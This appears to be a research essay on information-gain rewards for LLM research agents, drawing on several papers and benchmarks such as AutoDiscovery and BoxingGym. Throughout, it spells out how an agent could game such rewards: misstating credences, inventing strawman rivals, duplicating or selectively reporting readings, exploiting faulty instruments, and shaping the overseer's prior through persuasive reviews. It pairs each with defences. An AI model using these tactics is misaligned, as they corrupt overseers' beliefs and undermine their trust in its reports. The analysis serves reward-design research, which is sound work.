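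Auzina and colleagues also reward rises in log probability without penalizing falls, so the rewards no longer telescope to the net change. An agent whose credence drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and then returns to 0.5 earns 1 bit without any progress. This choice still gave the most stable training of those they tried, and their penalties for long games and repeated questions discourage such detours.

### Scoring the opening report as well

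The overseer can remove the incentive to understate by paying the agent the log score of its opening report too. The total becomes

log₂ p_0(h*) + [ log₂ p_T(h*) − log₂ p_0(h*) ] = log₂ p_T(h*).

The opening report doesn't affect the total, which depends only on the accuracy of the final report. The total is at most zero, which it reaches when the agent ends up certain and right. Giving the opening score slightly more than full weight would make an honest opening report strictly better than a dishonest one.

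For a fixed question, this reward still leads to good experiments. An honest agent's average final score equals the expected information gain minus the entropy of its prior, and that entropy is the same whichever experiment it runs. But if the agent also chooses the question, the reward favors questions it can already nearly answer, which credence weighting was meant to discourage. With the earlier test, which gives the wrong answer one time in ten, an agent that starts with a credence of 0.2 in R gets an average score of −0.36 bits for testing R. If it instead tests the strawman S, in which its credence is 0.01, the average is −0.056 bits. It would do better still to choose a question it can already answer with certainty, which needs no experiment.

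A more elaborate formula can't fix this if the overseer sees only the agent's reports and the experimental results. Take any reward rule and an agent that gives H1 and R equal credence. If its reports and experiments earn an average of a when H1 is true and b when R is true, it expects the midpoint of a and b. An agent that already knows the answer can make the same reports and run the same experiments, earning an average of a or b depending on which hypothesis is true. At least one of these is no lower than the midpoint, so the rule can't reward real uncertainty more than pretended uncertainty in both cases. An overseer might set a low and b high so that the reward is high only when the rival is true, but the agent decides which hypothesis to call the favourite, and it can list the one it knows to be true as the rival.

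A related defence is to check the agent's record over many questions. If the agent reports a credence of 0.5 for each of ten separate rivals, and its reports are honest, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024. This check would catch an agent that inflates the credence of every strawman, but not one that pairs each known law with an absurd alternative and makes the known law the rival half the time. Half of its rivals would then win, as a reported credence of 0.5 implies, and it would collect 1 bit per question for answers it already knew. To catch this, the overseer needs an opinion about the hypotheses that doesn't come from the agent.

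### Refilling the pool

The agent can also raise its reward again without misreporting anything. Once experiments have settled a question, H1 has nearly all the credence, the entropy is close to zero, and further tests earn the agent almost no reward. The agent can then write a new rival to H1. If every hypothesis still in the pool gets an equal share of credence, H1 falls back to 0.5 and the entropy returns to 1 bit. A decisive test refutes the new rival and earns that bit, so an agent that repeats this with 20 strawmen, one at a time, earns 20 bits.

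One remedy is to deduct reward for the fall in H1's credence when the newcomer is added. If H1 is true, the agent loses 1 bit when the newcomer is added and regains it when the newcomer is refuted, for a net gain of zero. Another remedy is to include a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the hypotheses in the pool is true, and take each newcomer's credence from it. If the catch-all starts at 0.01 and H1 has the rest, the agent can earn at most 0.0145 bits in total from refuting newcomers, however many it writes. But if the agent sets the catch-all's credence, it has a reason to set it high.

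Banning new hypotheses would be too strict, because nobody can list every hypothesis at the start. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had LLMs play Twenty Questions without a list of animals. Each round, the model removed some candidates from its pool and added others, with a uniform prior over the pool. A new animal had to fit all the earlier answers to get a substantial credence.

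### Credences that agents report in practice

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, software that keeps a permanent log of an LLM agent's hypotheses. When the agent proposes a hypothesis, it states a credence and gives a written reason. No reward depends on this credence. The agent may change it only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. It may declare a hypothesis supported only if the credence is 0.8 or above, and refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. In one logged case, the credence started at 0.35 and fell to 0.16, and the agent then marked the hypothesis refuted.

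The agent, running on GPT-5.5, worked on three questions about which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. It gave new hypotheses an average initial credence of 0.35 if it wrote them from scratch, 0.56 if an earlier hypothesis inspired them, 0.70 if they refined an earlier one and 0.81 if they merged several. Takahara and Mizoguchi consider this pattern internally consistent, since refined and merged hypotheses build on more evidence. At these credences, a typical merged hypothesis met the threshold for "supported" before the agent had tested it.

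Evidence moved the credences of some hypotheses across 0.5, in both directions, but every hypothesis that started above 0.7 stayed above 0.5 and ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two explanations: either the agent gave high credences only to hypotheses that warranted them, or it did not test those hypotheses severely enough. Their data don't show which is right. If twelve independent hypotheses each had a well-calibrated credence of 0.8, all twelve would hold up only about 7% of the time. But the agent's hypotheses were far from independent, because they were often descendants of one another.

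The validation check is also weaker than its name suggests, because for computational and analytical evidence the agent itself certifies that the result is trustworthy and then chooses the new credence. Takahara and Mizoguchi propose automatic checks or an independent auditor as a next step. A credence-weighted reward would also require the credences to add up to 1. Here they need not, so several hypotheses about the same question can all end above 0.8.

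*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) uses five LLM roles that each write a probability for every candidate they consider. Each role's probabilities must add up to 1, but its prompt influences how evenly they are spread. The contrarian is prompted to oppose the apparent consensus and spread its probability out, because "a peaked posterior is suspicious for a contrarian", while the replicator is prompted to concentrate on candidates that already have support. With five candidates, an even spread has an entropy of 2.32 bits, while 0.96 on one and 0.01 on each of the others has 0.32 bits. If the reward depended on these numbers, the contrarian's instructions alone could raise the maximum reward sevenfold. LLM-IDEA avoids this by scoring hypotheses and ranking experiments with ordinary code, without a language model.

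Neither team based its agents' rewards on the credences they stated. The reported results therefore show how agents state credences when they have no incentive to distort them, and a credence-based reward would create that incentive.

### Whether agents update as Bayes' rule requires

An overseer can accept the agent's prior and still calculate the posterior itself, as long as the hypotheses give explicit likelihoods. This guards against the agent claiming progress where none is possible. In DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds, Shetty and Braga-Neto found two laws with different names that predict identical forces in every experiment the agent may run. Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their credences unchanged, but an agent that states its own posterior could claim to have found out which law is true.

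If the agent updates the credences itself, its accuracy depends heavily on whether it uses a reasoning mode. Filbry and colleagues gave LLMs the priors and likelihoods for invented classes of protein and compared the models' posteriors with the exact ones. Without reasoning, the models updated poorly. In one case, Gemma-4-31B gave a class a credence of 0.643 without reasoning and the correct value, 0.967, with it.

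Some harder problems had no exact formula and needed a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it could not run code, it reported results from one it had never run. It gave one class a credence of 0.847, while the reference value was 0.261. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and got 0.266. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so such failures may be rarer in newer models.

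The same study found that credences from separate chats often contradict each other. In one test, the models gave probabilities for related statements about the future, such as two descriptions of the same event. When each question was asked in its own chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini's violations fell to 10% and Gemma's to one scenario in thirty. An overseer who collected the opening credence in one chat and the final credence in another could therefore reward a change that no experiment caused.

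An agent can update correctly from a prior it has reported dishonestly. The protein tests don't check for this, because Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior. If an agent's honest credence in R is 0.01 but it reports 0.5, then after one result against R, with the earlier likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, a correct update gives 0.1 from the reported prior and about 0.001 from the honest one.

Reading credences from inside the model might avoid relying on the agent's report. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer from earlier choices. A model trained to copy a Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with that program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the users' true choices. An untrained model did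 little better than the one in three expected by chance.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. In the model trained on true choices, those beliefs contained more information than its recommendations used, so a model's behaviour can reflect only part of the information it has inferred. But they trained the probes on the Bayesian program's exact posteriors, which an open research question doesn't have.

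## Measuring information gain under the overseer's beliefs

An agent that supplies its own credences can raise its reward by misstating them. The overseer can prevent this by putting their own credences into the formula and rewarding the agent for how far the result of each experiment it chooses moves those credences.

### Designing an experiment for someone else

Similarly, a drug company that believes in its new drug has to convince a regulator who doubts it. *Optimal Experimental Design for Another's Analysis* (Etzioni and Kadane, 1993) studies the general problem, in which one party designs the experiment and another analyses the data. The two agree on how bad each error would be but start from different priors. The paper asks how many observations the designer should take.

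In *A decision-theoretic approach to sample size determination under several priors*, De Santis and Gubbiotti extend this to three parties by giving the trial's planner a separate prior. The company must accept the regulator's estimate but judges it by the company's own beliefs. Under squared-error loss, the company's expected loss is its own remaining uncertainty plus the squared difference between its estimate and the regulator's.

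By their formula, the company needs more observations the more the two priors disagree. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each party's prior carries as much weight as ten observations, and the company wants an expected loss of at most 0.05. The company then needs 10 observations if the prior estimates agree, 11 if they differ by 0.1, and 38 if they differ by 0.8.

In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) replace the single regulator with a whole sceptical audience, such as journal referees. Their experimenter maximises

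λ × (expected payoff under the experimenter's own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected payoff under the least favourable prior in the audience).

With a large sample and enough weight on the audience, the best design assigns treatments at random. For any fixed assignment, some sceptic can hold a prior under which the data leave the question open. With a small sample and λ near 1, a hand-picked design is better. The blog post *Priors matter for optimal design of experiments*, on a related paper by three of the same economists, gives the example of a school superintendent who can send one pupil to a private school. The superintendent thinks family background explains most of the difference in results, so they would learn the most from sending a poor pupil. An agent that must convince a sceptical overseer has a reason to randomise which tubes get the extra substrate, even if it would itself learn more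 by choosing them.

### What the agent expects to earn

The experimenters in these models want a good decision at the end. An agent in training wants the reward, so the next step is to work out what the reward favours. Let p stand for the overseer's beliefs and q for the agent's. The overseer computes the realised gain from p alone. When the agent chooses an experiment e, it weights each possible result y by its own forecast:

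Expected reward = Σ q(y|e) × KL( p(h|y) ‖ p(h) ), summed over the results y.

The agent never has to report q, so it has nothing to misstate.

Suppose the overseer's credence in R (substrate inhibition) is 0.01 and the test is decisive. An agent that is sure R is false expects 0.0145 bits, the reward for refuting R. An agent whose credence in R is 0.5 expects the average of that reward and the 6.64 bits for confirming R, which is 3.33 bits, or 230 times as much. If the reward were instead the expected gain under the overseer's beliefs p, both agents would receive 0.081 bits.

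Measuring information gain under the overseer's beliefs roughly achieves what credence weighting was supposed to. The agent expects almost no reward from testing a strawman, and much more from testing a rival that it takes more seriously than the overseer does. For a decisive test, the expected reward equals the entropy of the agent's credences plus the KL divergence of the agent's credences from the overseer's.

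| Agent's credence in R (overseer's is 0.01) | Expected reward | Part due to the agent's own uncertainty | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0145 bits | 0 | 0.0145 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 0.081 bits | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 0.5 | 3.33 bits | 1 bit | 2.33 bits |
| 1 | 6.64 bits | 0 | 6.64 bits |

The agent in the last row already knows the answer and learns nothing from the experiment. It still earns the most, because the experiment corrects the overseer's badly mistaken belief. Whether this is a good use of laboratory time depends on whether other people already know the answer. If the result is in a textbook that the overseer hasn't read, citing it would have taken less work than running the experiment.

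The agent also has a reason to make its tests accurate, at least when it disagrees with the overseer. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that if two people hold different priors, each expects a more informative experiment to pull the other's belief further towards their own. The theorem always holds for two hypotheses but needs some ordering conditions for more. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) remarks that only one of the two people can be correct. An agent that gives R even odds expects the earlier test, which is wrong one time in ten, to raise the overseer's credence in R from 0.01 to 0.042 on average, with an expected reward of 0.08 bits. It expects a decisive test to raise that credence to 0.5 on average, with an expected reward of 3.33 bits. The overseer expects no change on average from either test.

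Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, found both a benefit and a drawback in this kind of disagreement. Their decision maker relies on an adviser who can gather and hide evidence but cannot forge it. An adviser with a different opinion works harder, partly because they expect the evidence to bring the decision maker closer to their view, but they also hide findings that contradict that view. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker should pick an adviser who disagrees at least a little.

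An agent rewarded by KL divergence has less reason to hide a contrary finding, since it earns a reward whichever way the overseer's credence shifts. But it can gain by hiding one of two findings that cancel out. If one reading favours R and an equally reliable one counts against it, reporting both leaves the overseer's credence in R at 0.01 and earns nothing, while reporting only the first earns 0.153 bits. The overseer can prevent this by taking readings directly from the instrument's log instead of from the agent's summary.

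### Rewards for misleading the overseer

KL divergence is positive whether the overseer's beliefs move towards the truth or away from it. Suppose the overseer thinks an instrument reads correctly nine times in ten, but the agent has found out that it always favours R, which is false. The agent runs the test, the instrument favours R, and the overseer's credence in R rises from 0.01 to 0.083. The agent earns 0.153 bits, even though the log of the overseer's credence in H1, the true law, has fallen by 0.111 bits.

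If the instrument had worked as the overseer believed, an agent sure that R is false would have expected 0.024 bits from the same test. The fault multiplies the agent's reward by more than six.

Repetition makes this much worse. If the agent submits three readings from the faulty instrument in one report, and the overseer treats them as independent, the credence in R rises from 0.01 to 0.88. The agent earns 5.3 bits, and the log score falls by 3.05. The agent can then pretend to discover the fault, which returns the overseer's credence to 0.01 and earns the agent another 2.95 bits. In total, the agent earns more than 8 bits with no net change in the overseer's credence.

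The agent can also inflate its measured information gain without a faulty instrument, by copying data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) finds this weakness in schemes that pay people for data according to its information gain. A contributor can raise the payment by submitting the same data several times, or by adding slightly altered copies, because anything that moves the posterior away from the prior counts as information.

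Reporting error rates honestly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the agent is sure that R is false, and it and the overseer agree on how reliable each test is. A decisive test earns 0.0145 bits. A test that errs 2% of the time earns 0.039 bits on average, because each error raises the overseer's credence in R to 0.33, which earns 1.29 bits. So an agent testing a strawman would choose the slightly worse test. The difference is small, but training can pick up small differences if they are consistent.

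Economists have found other cases in which a shared understanding of the experiment is not enough. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to be optimistic about a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The bureaucrat expects 1.7, and the politician openly disagrees, expecting 1.1. By the politician's forecast, a test that revealed the exact benefit would lower the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.1 on average, while a test that revealed only whether the benefit is 1.5 would raise it to 1.8. The two agree about how the test works, but the politician gains from their disagreement about which result is likely.

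An overseer has two partial defences that don't require knowing the truth. The first is to compare how much their beliefs move in total with how much their uncertainty falls. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that when someone updates correctly, a suitable measure of belief movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, and they build statistical tests on this result. The equality between average KL divergence and the average fall in entropy is another case of the same relation. In the example of the faulty instrument, the overseer's beliefs moved by more than 8 bits in total, but their entropy did not fall. Over many experiments, such an excess should stand out. But an honest agent that vindicates an improbable rival hypothesis also produces an excess, with 6.64 bits of movement for a 0.081-bit fall in entropy. The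 overseer can therefore use the test to decide which results to investigate, but somebody then has to check the instrument.

The other defence is to add the fault to the hypothesis pool, which works only if the overseer has thought of it. If the overseer starts with a credence of 0.05 that the instrument always favours R, three readings for R raise the credence in R to only 0.13, rather than 0.88. The agent's reward for changing the overseer's credence in R falls from 5.3 bits to 0.31 bits. Further readings for R eventually bring that credence back towards 0.01, because they fit a stuck instrument better than one that errs a tenth of the time.

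### Paying by the log score instead

A more direct repair changes what the reward measures. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, use a measure of information with three distributions in it:

Information = Σ r(h) × log₂ [ p(h|y) / p(h) ], summed over h.

It measures the information gained in moving from p(h) to p(h|y), evaluated under a third set of beliefs, r. If r is the overseer's own posterior, the formula gives the KL divergence, so the overseer in effect marks their own progress. If r puts all its weight on the true hypothesis, the formula gives the change in the log score. Unlike the KL divergence, this can be negative, and for the single reading from the faulty instrument it is −0.111. Catanach and Das took the measure from earlier work and used it to develop a way to rate experiments when an engineer's model of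 a system is wrong. They point out that choosing experiments by expected information gain is especially fragile in that situation, because the engineer uses the same wrong model to predict which data are worth collecting and to interpret them.

For a decisive test the two rewards are identical, because the posterior puts all its weight on the truth. The agent that gives R even odds still expects 3.33 bits. The rewards differ when the test is noisy or biased. The agent that is sure R is false now expects 0.003 bits from the test with 2% errors and 0.0145 bits from the decisive one, so it no longer has an incentive to pick the worse test. As long as the agent and the overseer agree on the error rates, the average reward is never negative and adding noise to a test never raises it.

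The log score also fits the original purpose of measuring information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the expected information gain as the improvement in log score that an experimenter expects from seeing the data. If the agent and the overseer had the same beliefs, rewards based on the KL divergence and on the log score would therefore be equal on average. Because the starting credence is now the overseer's, the agent can't increase its reward by understating it, as it could when it reported that credence itself. Detours in the overseer's beliefs also add nothing to the total reward, because the resulting rises and falls in the log score cancel.

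The agent can still gain by distorting the evidence, because its expected log score is highest when the overseer ends up with the same credences as the agent. An agent that is confident in H1 gains by making the case for H1 look stronger than the data allow, for instance by submitting duplicate readings that favour it. If H1 is true, the overseer reaches the right answer but has a misleading record of how well H1 was tested.

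The bigger difficulty is again that somebody has to establish which hypothesis is true, and where nobody can, the overseer needs a substitute. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020) proposes one for buyers of data who have no test set to check it against. The buyer pays each provider according to the mutual information between that provider's data and everyone else's. If the others report truthfully, a provider who tampers with their own data can only lower this quantity. An overseer of research agents could similarly reward readings that help predict what an independent laboratory finds. But the guarantee depends on that independence, because two copies of one agent that use the same faulty instrument would agree perfectly.

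### BoxingGym, where the evaluator knows the model

An evaluator who builds the world that the agent studies avoids the difficulties with both beliefs and ground truth. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides ten simulated environments for testing LLM agents, including predator and prey populations, the growth of dugongs and people's choices between money now and money later. Each environment is a program with hidden parameters, a prior over those parameters and an exact probability for every result. The evaluator can therefore estimate the expected information gain of any experiment by simulation, without asking the agent or a human for a credence.

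BoxingGym scores an agent's experiments by how much less informative they are than the best of 100 random ones. Among six models from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o had the smallest shortfall, and it also predicted well in several environments. But the two abilities don't always go together, since the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 predicted well in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments.

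Telling the models what they were studying often made their predictions worse after ten experiments. In some cases, a model assumed too much about the environment, for example that a signal fades equally in every direction, and did not revise the assumption. An agent rewarded for information gain under its own beliefs would have kept designing experiments around that mistake. The BoxingGym score uses the environment's prior, so the agent's assumption can't raise it.

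A second measure in BoxingGym is closer to the log-score reward because it rewards an agent for making another model's beliefs more accurate. After ten experiments, the agent writes an explanation for a novice, another LLM that has seen none of the data, and the benchmark checks the novice's predictions against the simulated truth. The novices predicted less accurately than the agents that had run the experiments, so the explanations did not convey everything the agents had learned.

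Gandhi and colleagues used these scores to compare agents, not to train them, so they didn't test whether an agent trained on the scores would learn to exploit the formula. The agent can propose any theory, but its proposals don't affect the information gain, which concerns only the hidden parameters of a model that Gandhi and colleagues chose. That makes BoxingGym a good place to train an agent to choose experiments, but it leaves open how to value rival hypotheses in a field where no one has the program that generates the data.

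### Getting credences from a real overseer

Outside a simulation, the overseer has to supply the credences. A training run of 10,000 episodes with five rivals each would need 50,000 of them, far more than a human expert could estimate carefully. They also have to be accurate at low probabilities, which people have the least practice estimating. If the overseer can say only that R's credence is between 0.001 and 0.05, the reward for refuting R could be anywhere from 0.0014 to 0.074 bits, a fiftyfold range. The reward for vindicating R varies by a much smaller factor, from 4.3 to 10 bits.

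An overseer who is unsure could give the lowest reward in the range, so that experiments testing strawmen earn little. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) similarly treats the prior as a variable, so that an experiment's value depends on a set of possible priors rather than a single one. The same approach suits a team whose members disagree. For that case, Burt's *Towards agreement* sets the more demanding goal of finding an experiment that will probably lead every member of a group with different priors to the correct decision.

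The overseer could also answer fewer and easier questions. *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model* (2019) considers experimenters who can't state a sensible prior for a complicated model but can state one for a simpler version. For the enzyme, an overseer might give a credence of 0.05 to "the rate falls at high concentration" and divide it among all the agent's detailed mechanisms for the fall. The overseer would still have to check that the agent has put each mechanism in the right family.

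Past research can supply a prior when the overseer has no opinion. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026) estimates the prior for a new study from the results of related earlier ones, such as drug trials in oncology. As the number of earlier studies grows, its designs become as good as those of someone who knew the correct prior. An overseer could likewise look up how often proposed exceptions to Michaelis–Menten kinetics have held up. But the scientists who proposed those exceptions mostly hoped they were right, so the historical rate would be too high for hypotheses from an agent that writes strawmen.

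People are also unreliable at reporting how much a result has changed their beliefs. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Suppose a weak result should raise the overseer's credence in R from 0.01 to 0.02, but the overseer raises it to 0.05. The agent then earns ten times the reward the evidence justifies, which gives it a reason to prefer many weak experiments to one strong one. The errors can be large. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) used a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found that people's beliefs moved about five times as much as the fall in their uncertainty justified. It is therefore safer to ask the overseer only for the prior and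 the error rates, and to compute the posterior with Bayes' rule.

A research agent may also shape its human overseer's prior. The overseer reads the agent's literature reviews, summaries and reasons for taking a rival seriously, and may get much of what they believe about the field from them. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2024), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, model an audience that takes published results at face value while researchers can bias them at a cost. They find that the best publication rule tolerates some manipulation, because preventing all of it can make research too expensive. Instead of biasing a result, an agent can more easily write a persuasive review that raises the overseer's credence in R from 0.01 to 0.5, and then earn 1 bit rather than 0.0145 bits for refuting R.

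If the overseer applies the log score to every change in belief, including those caused by reviews, the agent loses on the review what it gains from the refutation. Otherwise the overseer has to write down the credences before reading anything by the agent. The overseer can do this for substrate inhibition, which is in the textbooks, but has no earlier credence for a rival that the agent has just invented, and may have to rely on the agent's description alone.

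## Asking separate model instances how plausible a rival is

A language model can rate the plausibility of tens of thousands of newly invented rival hypotheses, which no human overseer could do. The overseer passes each rival to a judge, a model instance separate from the agent, and uses the judge's ratings as the credences in the reward. The agent can then influence the credences only through the text it writes, although it may learn to word that text persuasively.

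### From answers to a credence

The judge needs the research question, the hypotheses in the pool and the data collected so far. It must not see the result of the planned experiment, because the reward depends on credences from before the experiment. The overseer should also not tell the judge which hypothesis the agent favours or why the agent takes a rival seriously. In the enzyme example, the judge would read one neutral sentence each for H1 (the rate levels off), R (the rate drops at high concentration) and S (the reaction runs fastest with no substrate), in random order. It should rate them all in one chat, since the credences that Filbry and colleagues collected in separate chats often contradicted each other.

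The simplest way to get a number is to ask repeatedly whether a rival is true and count the answers. If k out of n answers are "true", a common estimate of the credence is (k + 1) / (n + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate above 0, because Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of 0. But they also impose a minimum of 1 / (n + 2). With 30 answers, a rival that never gets a "true" still has a credence of 1/32, or about 0.031, even if the right credence is one in a million.

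This minimum is high enough to bring back the strawman problem. Suppose the judge gives H1 a credence of 0.8, R 0.2 and ten strawmen 0.031 each. After the overseer rescales these to add up to 1, the strawmen total 0.24. Refuting them all in a single run earns 0.39 bits, while refuting R earns 0.24 bits. Lowering the minimum to 0.001 would take 998 answers per rival.

Counting answers also exaggerates the judge's confidence. A model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely word. At a temperature of 0.7, a model that gives "true" a probability of 0.75 answers "true" 83% of the time, and one that gives it 0.2 does so 12% of the time. Graded answers can reduce this problem. In February 2026, *AutoDiscovery* replaced true-or-false answers with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely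 true", scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. It also let the model decline to comment, to distinguish having no evidence from having balanced evidence.

An overseer who can see the model's token probabilities doesn't need to count how many instances answer "true". The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before writing it, so one run gives the probability of "true", however small. But many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. Also, when a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning often settles the answer, which pushes the probability of "true" close to 0 or 1.

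If several judges rate the same rival, the overseer has to pool their credences. Suppose two judges give S a credence of 0.01 and a third gives it 0.2. The mean is 0.073, so refuting S would earn 0.11 bits. Using the median, 0.01, would reduce the reward to 0.0145 bits. The median limits what an agent can gain by misleading one judge, but it also discards the credence of a single judge that is more accurate than the others.

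### Calibration on settled questions

A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the hypotheses to which it gives a credence of 0.2 are true. The overseer can check this on questions with known answers and correct the judge's numbers. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, show how much such a correction can matter. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of two variables and asked for the correlation between them, a number from −1 to 1. They used the token probabilities to work out how likely the model was to write each possible number, then smoothed these probabilities with a bell curve. They chose the curve's width, 0.4, to get the best log score on 300 correlations they had already computed from data.

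On 2,096 other pairs of variables, the model's most probable value had the right sign 78.8% of the time. The 95% intervals contained the true correlation 89.2% of the time, slightly less often than they should. Intervals based on a standard deviation that GPT-4o stated itself contained the true value only 49.1% of the time. GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 74% of the pairs, and also for 46 of 50 pairs whose names were random strings, so its stated standard deviation was a poor measure of its knowledge about a pair.

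Coverage alone is a weak test because wide intervals easily contain the true value, and when the model's guess is near zero, the calibrated interval covers about three quarters of the possible range. The log score is more informative. A uniform distribution from −1 to 1 scores −0.69 nats. The calibrated version averaged −0.27, but the version with the model's own standard deviation averaged −4.10, so an overseer using the uncorrected numbers would have scored much worse than one who assumed every value was equally likely.

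The correction has a large effect on rewards. Suppose the judge's best guess is a correlation of 0.5, and the rival hypothesis is that the correlation is negative. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the rival's credence is about 3 in 10 million, so refuting it earns almost nothing and confirming it earns 21.7 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the rival's credence is 0.12, so refuting it earns 0.18 bits and confirming it earns 3.1.

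Correlations are convenient for calibration because anyone with the data can compute thousands of them. Settled research hypotheses are scarcer, especially improbable ones. If an overseer collected 300 settled strawmen and none proved true, the overseer could conclude only that such hypotheses are true less than about 1% of the time. Gong and Castro Fernandez also say that the width needs retuning whenever the model, the prompt or the task changes.

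### Rewarding a change of mind

The closest working system to this procedure is AutoDiscovery, which its developers presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. It starts from a dataset, without a research question. LLM agents propose a hypothesis about the data, write code to test it and analyse the output. The system asks another agent whether the hypothesis is true, n times before showing it the results and n times afterwards. It rewards hypotheses for which the results changed this agent's answers. A tree search uses the rewards to decide which lines of enquiry to extend, but they aren't used to train the model.

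The system converts the answers into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). If k₁ answers are "true" before the results and k₂ afterwards, the two distributions are

Before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

After: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The KL divergence from the first to the second is the Bayesian surprise. In the original version, its size doesn't affect the reward. A hypothesis gets a reward of 1 if the mean crosses 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The next table shows the calculation for ten answers before and ten after.

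| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Mean before | Mean after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (doubted) | 0 (refuted) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2 (doubted) | 10 (confirmed) | 0.25 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 8 (believed) | 10 (confirmed) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 8 (believed) | 0 (refuted) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 1 |

The agent earns 1 if the data confirm a doubted hypothesis and nothing if the data refute it, so it can't profit from refuting strawmen. If the judge is calibrated and the results are clear enough to change its judgment, a test of a doubted hypothesis with credence c earns the point with probability c. The average reward is then 0.2 for testing R and 0.01 for testing S. This is close to the original idea of scaling the reward by the rival's credence, except that the agent earns the reward only when the rival proves true.

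The rule has a loophole at the threshold. If exactly half the first answers are "true", the mean starts at 0.5, and the published formula counts any change as a crossing. A claim that the judge is as likely to call true as false, such as one about an arbitrary detail of the data, could therefore earn a point whichever way the test came out. The February 2026 revision replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one proportional to the change in the mean. That removes the jump at 0.5 but again rewards refuting a hypothesis the judge already doubted. In the table's example, the mean moves by 0.11 when the data refute the doubted hypothesis and by 0.34 when they confirm it.

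The combined distribution also differs from a posterior under Bayes' rule. It counts the earlier answers again, so its mean is about halfway between the two sets of answers. The developers tested this with the statement that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, which GPT-4o initially gave a credence of 0.96. After the model read 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, as if its earlier answers had no influence. Combining the two sets gave 0.74, and the developers argue that this justifies the explicit update. But if the 50 statements cancel out, Bayes' rule leaves the credence at 0.96. As with human credences, it is safer to take only the prior from the judge.

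The developers compared their search with four simpler ones on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. Their search found 5 to 29% more hypotheses that surprised the model. They also had people with a master's or doctoral degree in a technical subject rate hypotheses from four of the datasets, with three raters for each. About 67% of the model's surprises also surprised the raters, compared with only 11% when the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising when asked directly. This is a good reason to ask a judge for its credence before and after the evidence and calculate the surprise from the two.

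The model's agreement with the human raters is encouraging, but it shows only that they often favor the same side. It doesn't establish that a hypothesis given a credence of 0.03 by the model has a 3% chance of being true. The raters came from an online recruitment service, and many didn't know the dataset's field well, although agreement was similar (62%) among those most familiar with it.

In these experiments, the same model proposed the hypotheses and supplied the beliefs. GPT-4o did both in the main runs, with 30 answers per belief, and o4-mini did both in a second set, with eight. The developers used one model for both because they wanted to extend what that model knows. An overseer who wants to know what the wider field finds plausible has less reason to make the same choice.

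### When earlier findings already imply the result

A judge's estimate reflects what the agent has already found only if the overseer includes those findings in the prompt. Without them, an agent could refute R, reword it and refute it again, earning the full reward each time. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem in AutoDiscovery, which judged every hypothesis as though it were the first.

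Agarwal and colleagues reran the belief step on hypotheses from five datasets, this time giving the judge the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. They counted a hypothesis as surprising if its test moved the judge's mean belief by at least 0.3. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell by 37.5% from 85. They call the surprises that disappeared spurious, because earlier findings had already suggested the answer.

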